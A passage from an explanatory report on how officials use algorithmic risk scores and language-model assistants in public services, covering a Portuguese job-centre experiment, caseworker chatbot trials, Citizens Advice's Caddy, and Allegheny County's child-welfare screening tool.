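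Another problem is that a counsellor can lower a high rating but cannot raise it, so any characteristic that often produces high ratings will tend to be associated with lowered ratings, even if counsellors have no opinion about it. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because being over 56 raised the model's ratings more than a degree did, but the control group showed no comparable tendency to lower the ratings of older claimants.

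### What happened to accuracy

The published results cover the 5,728 cases that the model rated high. The researchers used a regression to compare the accuracy of final ratings with and without the list, allowing for the model's risk score and the quarter of the year. They found that:

- When college education was not among the six factors, counsellors who saw the list were right 3.5 percentage points less often than those who saw only the score.
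- When college education was among them, the loss was a further 10.4 points, making 13.9 in all.

The control group had no list, so the researchers worked out whether college education would have appeared on one. A loss of 13.9 points means 139 more wrong ratings per thousand cases in which college education did appear.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew counsellors' attention to the disagreement and away from everything else. For example, a 58-year-old accountant might have a high rating and a list that includes her age, her two years out of work and her degree. A counsellor who thinks degrees help people find jobs may see "college education" on the list, decide the model has made a mistake, and lower the rating without considering the other five factors much. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what counsellors paid attention to.

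Another regression separates ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed. The table shows sums of the regression's terms, which give the full difference between counsellors who saw the list and those who did not.

| Counsellor's choice | College education on the list? | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
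| Kept the high rating | Yes | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
| Changed it | No | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
| Changed it | Yes | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

Most of the extra loss came from changed ratings. The smaller loss among kept ratings could be due to chance. (The list may also have influenced which ratings counsellors changed, so the rows do not compare exactly the same kinds of case.)

### More confident, and about what?

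When college education appeared on the list and counsellors kept the high rating anyway, they were more confident than counsellors without the list, but no more accurate. Wan and colleagues think the list reduced confusion. It gives a counsellor surprised by a graduate's high rating a reason for it, which may make the counsellor feel surer without showing whether the rating is right.

The researchers also report that showing college education reduced confidence among counsellors who changed the rating. They base this on a regression term of −0.33, which is the display's effect on confidence when counsellors changed a rating minus its effect when they kept it. But counsellors who saw the list and changed the rating were only 0.06 points less confident than colleagues who changed similar ratings without a list. The list therefore made counsellors who agreed with the model more confident and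 had little effect on the confidence of those who overrode it, even though their accuracy fell sharply.

The 2022 paper examines only confidence, and how it changes when the listed factors match counsellors' beliefs. The researchers identified the seven characteristics that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, including age and previous long-term unemployment. They compared lists containing at least four of the seven with lists containing none. Among counsellors who could see the lists, well-matched lists were associated with a relative gain in confidence of 0.28 points.

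Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but in their regression nearly all of the gain reflects low confidence among counsellors whose list had none of the seven characteristics. These counsellors were 0.25 points less confident than counsellors with no list, while those who saw a well-matched list were only 0.03 points more confident. Unfamiliar factors seem to have unsettled counsellors more than familiar ones reassured them. A second measure fits the researchers' interpretation better. Among counsellors who raised a rating, seeing two or more of the factors that usually went with raising it added about 0.18 points compared with having no list.

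The two papers are not fully comparable, because the 2022 measure counts which characteristics appear on the list, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the score. Suppose a degree appears among the reasons for a high rating, and the counsellor lowers the rating. The 2022 paper counts this towards a match with the counsellor's beliefs, because a degree is one of the characteristics that usually lead counsellors to lower a rating. The later paper counts it as a conflict. The safest conclusion from both papers is that a list of factors can change how sure officials feel for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

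### Six centres

The published standard errors, which measure how much an estimate might vary by chance, imply a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 6.4 points for the 3.5-point loss and 4.5 to 16.3 points for the further loss of 10.4. These intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers randomised six job centres, and cases within a centre tend to have similar results since they share a local labour market, a manager and a group of counsellors.

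Researchers usually allow for this by clustering the standard errors, which treats cases from the same centre as partly repeating each other. Wan and colleagues mention no such adjustment, and their standard errors are about as large as 5,728 independent cases would produce. If differences between centres accounted for just 1% of the variation in accuracy, the standard error of the 3.5-point loss would roughly triple to more than 4 points, and the loss could not be distinguished from zero.

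The small number of centres also limits how statistically significant any result can be, and no adjustment can remove that limit. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three. Even if the actual division showed the largest loss of the 20, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in 20, or one time in ten if an equally large gain also counted. A two-sided test based on the actual randomisation could therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold. The randomisation test in the 2022 paper instead reshuffles individual cases, as if the researchers had assigned the list claimant by claimant.

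The further 10.4-point loss is less vulnerable to this criticism than the 3.5-point one. It compares cases with and without college education on the list within the same centres, so a centre's general advantage in predicting applies to both and cancels out. The 2022 paper defends its own result in a similar way, arguing that differences between centres alone would be unlikely to produce a larger effect whenever the lists matched better. A local change specific to graduates, such as the closure of a large graduate employer near one of the three centres with the list, would not cancel out.

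The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but they differed in how many claimants they saw each month, which could affect how carefully they read a list.

### One conflict, found afterwards

The model had 95 inputs, and a researcher who searches that many for a disagreement has a good chance of finding one. Wan and colleagues searched for unusual overrides rather than for mistakes, so a striking result was not their reason for choosing college education. But they used the control group's overrides both in defining the conflict and in the comparison. They could have avoided this by asking counsellors about graduates before the experiment began. That would have been feasible, because Nova SBE's team had already surveyed counsellors and held focus groups about the older model.

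The study covered only one conflict between the list and counsellors' beliefs, so it also cannot separate the effect of disagreement from anything else peculiar to graduates with a high rating. The general claim about conflicting beliefs would be much stronger if the list had also done harm when it contradicted counsellors about, say, nationality or job training.

### A year that nobody predicted

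Someone who registered in November 2019 had a year to find work, and most of that year fell during the pandemic. A high rating is correct if the claimant stays unemployed, so a collapse in hiring makes high ratings more accurate and turns reasonable decisions to lower them into mistakes. Consistent with this, final ratings were about 8 percentage points more accurate for people who registered in the first half of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019.

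The researchers adjusted for the quarter in which each person registered, but they made the same adjustment for all six centres, even though a town that depends on tourism would have had a worse year than one with a hospital and a university. The pandemic also affects how to interpret the main result. If seeing "college education" led counsellors to lower more graduates' ratings, more of those decisions would have been right in a normal year. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the pilot, which seems wise.

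In any year, a high rating would also appear as a mistake in the data if it led to help that got the claimant a job.

### Overall effects and earlier papers

A manager deciding whether to add the panel would want to know its effect on all claimants, including those with low and medium ratings. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that, across all claimants in the same experiment, explanations had a small positive effect on confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of decisions.

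This need not contradict the later paper, because an average over everyone can hide serious harm in a minority of cases. The 2021 paper may also have used a different measure of quality, since the researchers did not collect the final outcomes until December of that year. Either way, an office that paid for the panel would have got slightly more confident counsellors and no better decisions. The null result with Dutch police officers concerned only trust, while this one concerns the quality of decisions.

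In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (2020), Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues combined several methods to study how counsellors used the service's risk ratings and how far they detached themselves from the decision. They concluded that the promised benefits of data-driven decisions, such as more equal treatment, are complicated to achieve in a public agency.

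The agency was already deploying the new model nationally before the outcomes were known, and planned to finish in early 2021, according to Nova SBE. The school also reports that the new model performed better than the one in use, which was a reason to go ahead. But that result is only about the model's predictions, so it gives a manager no reason to choose a screen that shows factors over one that doesn't.

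There is some sign of a similar problem outside government. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied a large multinational fashion company. They argue, as their title indicates, that people may perform worse with an algorithm they can interpret. This makes the Portuguese result more believable but doesn't confirm it, because decisions about clothing differ greatly from decisions about claimants.

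### When the counsellor knows better

Wan and colleagues accept that a conflicting belief may sometimes be the better one. Counsellors may have information that the model lacks, as those in the Flemish study by Ernst and colleagues seemed to, and their disagreement could then improve the decision. Wan and colleagues say an organisation cannot tell in advance whether a disagreement will make the decision better or worse.

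The results weakly suggest that this was true here. In the control group, ratings that counsellors changed were much less accurate than ratings they kept, by 43 percentage points in cases where college education would not have been on the list. Random overrides would produce roughly the same gap, so it is not a sign of terrible judgment. If the model's high ratings are right 72% of the time and a counsellor changes some of them at random, the ones he keeps will be right 72% of the time and the ones he changes 28%.

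However, the gap was only 16 points when the list would have included college education. Suppose that counsellors without the list were right in 72% of the ordinary cases where they kept a high rating. (That figure is invented, but the differences come from the regression.) They would then have been right about 56% of the time when they changed the rating of someone whose list would have included a degree, so these overrides would have done more good than harm. Counsellors who saw the list would have been right in about 36% of such overrides.

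On this reading, the counsellors' opinion of graduates was useful as long as they applied it selectively. They may have lowered the rating of a graduate with good prospects and left others alone. Once the screen showed that the degree was a reason for the high rating, they may have started to dispute the weight the model gave to degrees in general. The experiment can't confirm this, and the pandemic and the six centres also limit this reading. But it suggests that training counsellors to defer to the model about graduates would be the wrong response.

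### Four proposals

Wan and colleagues conclude that showing officials what a model has learned is not enough. They set out four requirements for better communication but did not test any of them.

- **Understanding.** Counsellors should know how the developers trained the model, and possible reasons for surprising patterns, such as why college education goes with higher risk.
- **Reciprocity.** Information should also flow the other way, so that the system takes account of what counsellors believe.
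- **Negotiability.** The two sides should be able to set out arguments and evidence, identify biases and compare how confident each is.
- **A shared reality.** Counsellors should find out where they went wrong and where the model did.

Understanding would have helped with the accountant's degree, but only if somebody knew why the model had learned the pattern. Showing the counsellor a plausible guess could do more harm than showing no reason. Reciprocity could begin with something simple, such as a box where the counsellor enters a job offer or an employer's promise to rehire. Negotiability is the most ambitious of the three, and it would take time that a counsellor with people waiting does not have.

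The shared reality is the easiest to picture, because the service already holds most of the records. Each year, it could show each centre which graduates the model had rated high, what the counsellors decided, and how many of those graduates were still out of work twelve months later. The 2022 paper proposes a related check in which managers would audit counsellors' decisions and confidence as well as the model. If counsellors were right about most of the graduates whose ratings they lowered, the developers would have reason to re-examine how the model treats a degree.

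## Trials of language-model assistants for benefits staff

A caseworker who asks a language-model assistant whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income can check the answer in a minute if the assistant shows her the rule and she reads it. A counsellor who lowers a graduate's rating, by contrast, has to wait a year to learn whether he was right. The cash gift counts as income under the rules of SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots built on GPT models generally get this right, but can also answer that the client need not report the gift.

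### Checking the source instead of the model

Many of these assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a fixed set of documents, such as a state's policy manual, for passages relevant to the question. A language model uses those passages to write an answer, which appears on screen with links or quotations. The caseworker can then check the answer against the rule without knowing anything about the model, including whether its stated reasons reflect how it reached the answer.

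With a link to the manual, a caseworker can easily check whether the quoted sentence is really there and whether it supports the answer. It is harder to see whether another page contains an exception. One of Gosciak and colleagues' questions is about whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are at least 60 or legally disabled can. If the client is 40 and not disabled, a chatbot could quote word for word the sentence that allows the deduction and still give the wrong answer.

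Improving the quotations a chatbot provides can also make its answers less accurate. Nava PBC built a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, and staff it interviewed had said they wanted to know where the chatbot's information came from. The company tried two ways of supplying the chatbot with reference material. One gave more accurate answers but less helpful quotations, and the other did the reverse, so the company developed a third method to combine the advantages of both.

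### Forty-five questions about food benefits

Gosciak and colleagues tested what caseworkers do with unsourced answers. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on a federal dataset of errors in real cases, and two experienced auditors confirmed the correct answer to each.

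A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with each question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had selected the suggestions beforehand and decided how many of the 45 would be wrong, from none to 21.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average share of questions they got right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49.0% |
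| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76.3% |

Guessing would have produced a score of 20% to 25%. The questions were meant to be hard, and the caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work.

Thirty-five of the questions had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right on their own and 73% with a correct suggestion. An incorrect suggestion cut their accuracy by 18 percentage points.

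Whether the suggestions helped more than they hurt depended on how much staff already knew. On the hardest questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. On the easiest, it raised accuracy only from 75% to 85%, while an incorrect one cut it by about two-thirds, or 50 points. One wrong suggestion on an easy question therefore cancelled the benefit of about five right ones, so a chatbot would have to be right more than 83% of the time to improve accuracy on those questions. This is a rough estimate, because only four of the questions were easy. Nava's real chatbot got 85% of the study's questions right when they were multiple-choice, and 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

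The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was close to zero (0.04). Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and those with an inaccurate chatbot agreed with it about as often as those with an accurate one. They spent about 37 seconds on each question, no longer than the control group. They had no source to open, so they could only compare a suggestion with what they already believed, which was wrong about half the time on these questions.

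### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's but began to lag when the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and the gap was large once it was right more than 90% of the time. Caseworkers given the most accurate suggestions scored 76%, although copying every suggestion would have earned them at least 96%. On hard questions, they averaged 65% even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this the *AI underreliance plateau*, meaning that people consistently perform below the quality of the help available to them.

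Each question in the test had one right answer, so a caseworker who rejected a correct suggestion got the question wrong. The caseworkers with the best chatbots must therefore have rejected nearly a quarter of the correct suggestions they saw.

"Plateau" suggests that improving the chatbot stops helping at some point, but the same gap could appear without that. Suppose that caseworkers are right 73% of the time after a correct suggestion and 19% of the time after an incorrect one, roughly as they were on the 35 questions, however good the chatbot is overall. If the chatbot is right in a share p of cases, then

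caseworker accuracy = 0.73 × p + 0.19 × (1 − p)

This is a straight line: each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about half a point to the caseworkers' accuracy, so they fall further behind as the chatbot improves, even though they treat its advice the same way throughout. The actual results were flatter at the top. Caseworkers' accuracy rose by 3 points between the second-best and best groups of chatbots, where the line predicts about 6. With only 17 people in one of those groups, that difference could easily be chance. The gap between caseworkers and chatbot is well established, but this experiment does not show that an agency whose chatbot is right 85% of the time would gain nothing from a better one.

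Gosciak and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of trust. More trust would have helped this group, because most of the chatbots were more accurate than the caseworkers. Caseworkers who believed their chatbot was accurate scored higher, whether or not it was. Staff who already knew most of the answers would gain much less from trusting a chatbot more, and would lose more when it was wrong.

The researchers suggest that verbatim citations from policy documents might help, since a caseworker with the time and motivation could use them to find and verify the right answer. They did not test this. They cite earlier research in which citations increased people's trust, and say they are now studying whether citations also improve accuracy. They do not appear to have published the results yet.

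The participants help people apply for benefits, often from a dozen or more programmes. They are not the government eligibility workers who decide whether a household gets food benefits. Those workers have more training in SNAP and deal with fewer programmes, so they would presumably find more of the questions easy, and wrong suggestions would be a bigger danger relative to the benefit of right ones.

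The conditions were also unusual. For each question, the researchers picked the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible incorrect one. Caseworkers did not have to write a prompt, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, although in an office they could check the manual when in doubt. More than a third failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, but the results were similar without them.

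### Fourteen weeks with a real chatbot

Nava's chatbot answers from documents that the company has vetted, gives direct citations and links, and replies that it does not know when a question falls outside those documents. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations in Los Angeles County.

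About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they averaged 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites that dealt with new clients quickly than at those that worked with the same people for months, and the heaviest users tended to work where managers and colleagues encouraged it. There were some signs that the chatbot made programme rules easier to learn, but Chen and colleagues call these inconclusive because too few people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a library entry for the full report, makes the claim more firmly, stating that the tool reduced learning costs.

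Chen and Esposito both work for Nava, which has an interest in the outcome. Chen is also a co-author of the 125-caseworker experiment, although their other co-authors are at universities. Their headline finding is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. This estimate is based on the experiment, in which people saw preselected suggestions, rather than on caseworkers' decisions during the pilot. It also seems to be a relative increase, since accuracy in the experiment rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%.

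The case study does not report how often caseworkers opened the sources. That figure would have been the first indication of whether citations work as explanations in a busy office or only reassure caseworkers by being there.

### Drafting questions in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance adjudicators, the state officials who decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for payments. If a claimant says she quit because the workplace was unsafe and her employer disagrees, the adjudicator sends one or both of them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks.

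The assistant reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as how the employer responded to the claimant's concerns about COVID-19. The adjudicator chooses some of them and can add instructions, and the assistant drafts the questions. It makes no recommendation about the claim. The assistant is closest to the note of missing facts, one of the four additions to the counsellor's screen at the start of this report, because it helps the official work out what to ask.

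Eight adjudicators each worked with the assistant in some weeks and without it in others. They wrote 788 drafts of questions for real past claims. Six members of the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the assistant useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. Half thought it saved time, but the average saving was four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with it (4.3 instead of 3.8), but the reviewers showed no clear preference for their assisted drafts (p = 0.37). In complicated cases, adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing.

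Reviewers preferred the assistant's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31%. A manager who saw only this comparison might well have bought the system. But reviewers also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote unaided to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average, and they had no backlog to clear and knew their work would be judged. Magesh and colleagues describe the assistant's advantage over the original questions as significant, but with 90 comparisons it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.1), while the unaided adjudicators' advantage did (p = 0.001).

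The researchers found little sign that adjudicators relied on the assistant too much or too little. Adjudicators sent its draft unchanged in 22% of cases and discarded it almost entirely in 1%. Reviewers preferred both the edited drafts and the responses adjudicators wrote alone to the assistant's unedited drafts. In effect, editing brought the assistant's drafts up to the standard adjudicators would have reached without it.

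Two adjudicators said that the assistant often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred these adjudicators' assisted drafts, and the improvement closed a gap between them and their colleagues. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such a tool could make decisions more consistent and help new staff. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from two people whom the researchers selected based on their survey answers.

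The assistant ran on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small and old model by current standards, because the claimants' data could not leave the state's systems. A stronger model's output might need less editing, but any agency that had to keep its data in-house would face a similar limit on which models it could use.

### Evidence without a verdict

The Los Angeles experiment showed people an answer with no evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, instead showed people evidence without giving them the answer. Their participants were members of the public, not officials, recruited through an online platform to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate.

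An AI fact-checker first searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI system decide where it was confident and gave people the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided raters did better. One group of raters then worked without help, while nine others each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. Some of the results, compared with unaided raters, were:

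| What raters saw | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
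| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only display that reliably improved accuracy over all 280 sentences. Showing raters the AI system's reasoning and verdict improved their accuracy substantially when the system was right, but reduced it by about as much when the system was wrong. Jain and colleagues say that only the quotations achieved the ideal of helping when the system was right and doing no harm when it was wrong. The quotations differed less clearly from the verdict alone than this suggests, because the verdict also helped when it was right, and the harm it seemed to do when it was wrong was not statistically significant.

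The quotations may have been harmless partly because a rater who saw only the evidence could still reach the right conclusion when the fact-checker had found good evidence but misinterpreted it.

This result gives reason to doubt that links to sources make an assistant safe. Nava's chatbot gives its answer together with its sources, as do the British and American tools described below. The nearest equivalent in this experiment was the display with quotations, reasoning and a verdict. It caused overreliance, even though the researchers had warned raters that the verdict could be wrong and the evidence misleading. Caseworkers might do better, since a policy manual is more authoritative than a web search and they know how to use it, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

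Hiding the verdict can also make raters less accurate. When the AI system was right, raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only search results and quotations. If an assistant is nearly always right, an office could lose more by withholding its answers than it gains by preventing overreliance. The evidence-only display makes most sense for questions on which the assistant is unsure, which are the questions Jain and colleagues used to test it.

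The quotations no longer helped in a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate. Experienced officials may be more like the raters in this later round.

Practice also makes one of the main results harder to interpret. When the AI system decided the confident cases and people with quotations decided the rest, 91.3% of the final answers were correct, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, before the raters had gained experience. With unaided raters from the later round, the figure was 90.3%, so some of the gain probably came from practice. People without the tool had also improved in Colorado. The comparison between the nine displays and unaided work avoids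 this problem because all ten groups took part in the same round.

### Answers that a supervisor approves

Caddy is a British assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a charity with about 250 local offices in England and Wales that answers questions about benefits, debt and housing. An adviser types in a client's question, and Caddy searches the charity's own guidance and the government's website and drafts an answer with links. According to Stanford Law School, a supervisor rather than the adviser then reviews, edits and approves the draft. *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' documentation, describes the tool as designed for offices where experienced staff can verify the answers before the adviser sees them.

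The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK government, developed an AI assistant called Caddy with a local Citizens Advice office and ran a randomised trial of it. The team's summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of the assistant's answers were good enough to go to advisers unchanged, and that answers took about four minutes to arrive, including review. Advisers with access were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. The results come from more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

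These are the developers' own figures, and none of them directly measures whether the advice was correct. Confidence is a poor measure of correctness, because the Los Angeles caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot were unrelated to its accuracy. The 80% figure includes any bad drafts that supervisors failed to notice, and a supervisor who finds four drafts in five acceptable may come to read the fifth less carefully.

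Supervision also changes who needs the explanation, because the supervisor has to open the links and compare them with the draft. The adviser receives an answer that an experienced colleague has approved, so she can reasonably rely on it more than on a chatbot's. But only the adviser has spoken to the client, and if she left a relevant fact out of her question, the supervisor may approve an answer that doesn't apply to that client.

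The developers seem to have relaxed supervisor review as Caddy spread. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that supervisors still reviewed every draft in March 2025. More than 40 offices now use Caddy, and it sends answers for human checks "when needed", according to the Incubator's web page *Building better frontline services*. The page does not explain who or what decides when a check is needed. If the software decides by its own confidence, as in the DeepMind experiment, its confident mistakes will go straight to the adviser. In that experiment, the AI system was wrong on about 8% of the sentences it was confident enough to decide alone.

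### A policy navigator for eligibility staff

In May 2026, the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced a similar tool, the SNAP Policy Navigator, for staff who work on SNAP eligibility. According to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026), a caseworker can ask, for example, how a change in income would affect a client's benefits, and get an answer in plain language with cited sources and suggested next steps. The tool draws on federal regulations, parts of state manuals and official directives. Jana Rhyu of Code for America said that it clarifies policy and leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworker.

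That division is less clear during an actual interview. For example, if the only open question is whether a gift counts as income, an answer about policy settles the case. The stakes for agencies are also rising, because a 2025 federal law ties each state's share of benefit costs to its payment error rate.

The announcement included no results. Tests of the underlying models give some idea of how often staff might need to disagree with such a tool. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) measures how well models help people with SNAP, and in October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9%. Its questions differ from those used by Gosciak and colleagues, so the scores are not comparable, and a tool that searches the right manual may do better than a model alone. But the score is a reason to test the navigator with eligibility staff, including on questions it gets wrong.

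### When the source is the case file

Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services for *Fault Lines* (2026). One of them, a council employee, described a social worker in England who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary said something completely different from the assessment. The social worker noticed because she read the summary, and the council employee said the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

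The story is second-hand, and it cannot show how often such mistakes get through, since people only tell stories about the ones they catch. But it illustrates a difference between summaries and answers about policy. The social worker could recognise the mistake because she knew the case. A colleague who took over the case later, with only the summary, would have had no reason to doubt the summary. The same employee said that more than a thousand people a month were accessing ChatGPT from the council's network. Staff who use a general chatbot this way lack the vetted sources and the supervisor that an official tool might provide.

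Researchers have also used case files to test whether a model can recognise what matters in them. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, a team worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families' cases stayed open for so long. Each family had a plan with agreed activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The team ran a version of Llama 3.1 on local computers and asked it whether each note in 100 families' files showed progress on one of these activities. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes and labelled them by hand.

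The model was less reliable on longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. Its agreement with the human reader, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for cases that had lasted up to 145 days, 0.40 for those of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. The model tended to label cases as progressing when the human reader saw no progress. Longer cases more often involved courts, outside services and visits to children living away from home.

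No caseworkers used these labels to make decisions, so the study cannot show whether they would have caught the mistakes. The researchers told the model to answer strictly "Yes" or "No". A caseworker who saw "Yes" beside a note would have to read the whole note to check it, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. If the tool also quoted the sentence it took as progress, she could check that label in seconds. A "No" is harder to support this way because there is no sentence to quote. Omissions from a summary are harder to support for the same reason.

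## Records and reviews of systems in use

A system in daily use logs its recommendations and officials' decisions for longer than the few weeks a trial lasts. From this log, managers can most easily calculate the follow rate, the share of recommendations that officials accepted.

### Two offices, one follow rate

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right, and each overrides 50. In the first office, all 50 overrides correct a mistake, so the office ends with 950 right decisions. In the second, staff choose the 50 at random. On average, 45 of those recommendations were right and five were wrong, so the office ends with about 860 right decisions. Both offices follow the system 95% of the time, but compared with accepting every recommendation, the first makes 50 more right decisions and the second about 40 fewer.

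A manager who knew the outcomes could tell the two offices apart by the share of overrides that were right, which is 100% in the first and 10% in the second. An office at 30% would be showing some judgment, but its overrides would still reduce the number of right decisions, because 35 of the 50 would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Often nobody knows the outcomes. If a screener closes a report of neglect without an investigation, the agency may never learn whether the child was safe. In Allegheny County, a software fault gave researchers a way to identify bad recommendations without knowing the outcomes.

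### When the Allegheny score was wrong

After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros where a family's records contained something else. The tool then calculated its score from the wrong inputs, and screeners saw a number that was too low or too high, usually by a little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. (The number on the screen was then the higher of two forecasts, one of removal from home and one of another report to the hotline.)

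Screeners sent for investigation only 66% of the reports that the tool had marked as mandatory investigations, and only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. More than half of the investigations of reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that score range.

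This looks like the first of the two offices, but the pattern would have been much the same if screeners had never looked at the score, because they could still read in the database the records that the fault hid from the model. The best evidence that they did use the score is that the share of the highest-risk reports they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the share of all reports they sent stayed at around 45%.

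The 57% figure compares mistaken marks with correct ones, so it cannot show whether mistaken marks led to unnecessary investigations. That requires a comparison with similar reports that had no mark. In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) made this comparison with a regression. Their estimates imply that a mistaken mark roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Those investigations were also less likely to end in services or a reopened case. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias where closing a report needed approval. They also caution that the fault was not random, since it depended partly on what was in a family's records.

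De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation of the score might have helped or hindered staff. Staff might have noticed the fault if the screen had listed the score's inputs, since a screener who had just read about four earlier referrals would have wondered why the list showed none. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped reading the records, where they could find the mistakes. The log doesn't show which would have happened. It also covers only screeners who had learned the job without a score, and a newcomer might have less practice at reading the records.

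### The racial gap, with and without the workers

Overrides can also change whom an agency investigates. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers had reduced a racial disparity in the tool's recommendations. That April, the county told the researchers that it used a different dataset for its own analysis, partly because theirs contained errors in identifying individual children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the share of children whom the agency investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where workers had discretion.

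| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The second analysis still supported the main finding that the gap would have been much larger without the workers. But the result on accuracy changed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, while in the second it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers no longer think their data can show which is better. A manager who had read only the first paper might have told staff to override the tool less often.

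The last row shows the share of children whom the tool rated high risk, as if an agency had investigated all of them and nobody else. No office ever worked that way. Such an agency would investigate 58% of all children, a larger share than the workers investigated in either group. The additional investigations may explain some of the larger gap, but probably not all of it, since the gap was 11.7 points even among the 26% of children whose ratings were high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

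The first two rows show that workers reduced the disparity compared with a hypothetical automatic system, but the gap in Allegheny was about the same as before the tool was in use. Fogliato and colleagues also found that introducing the tool had no significant effect on racial disparities.

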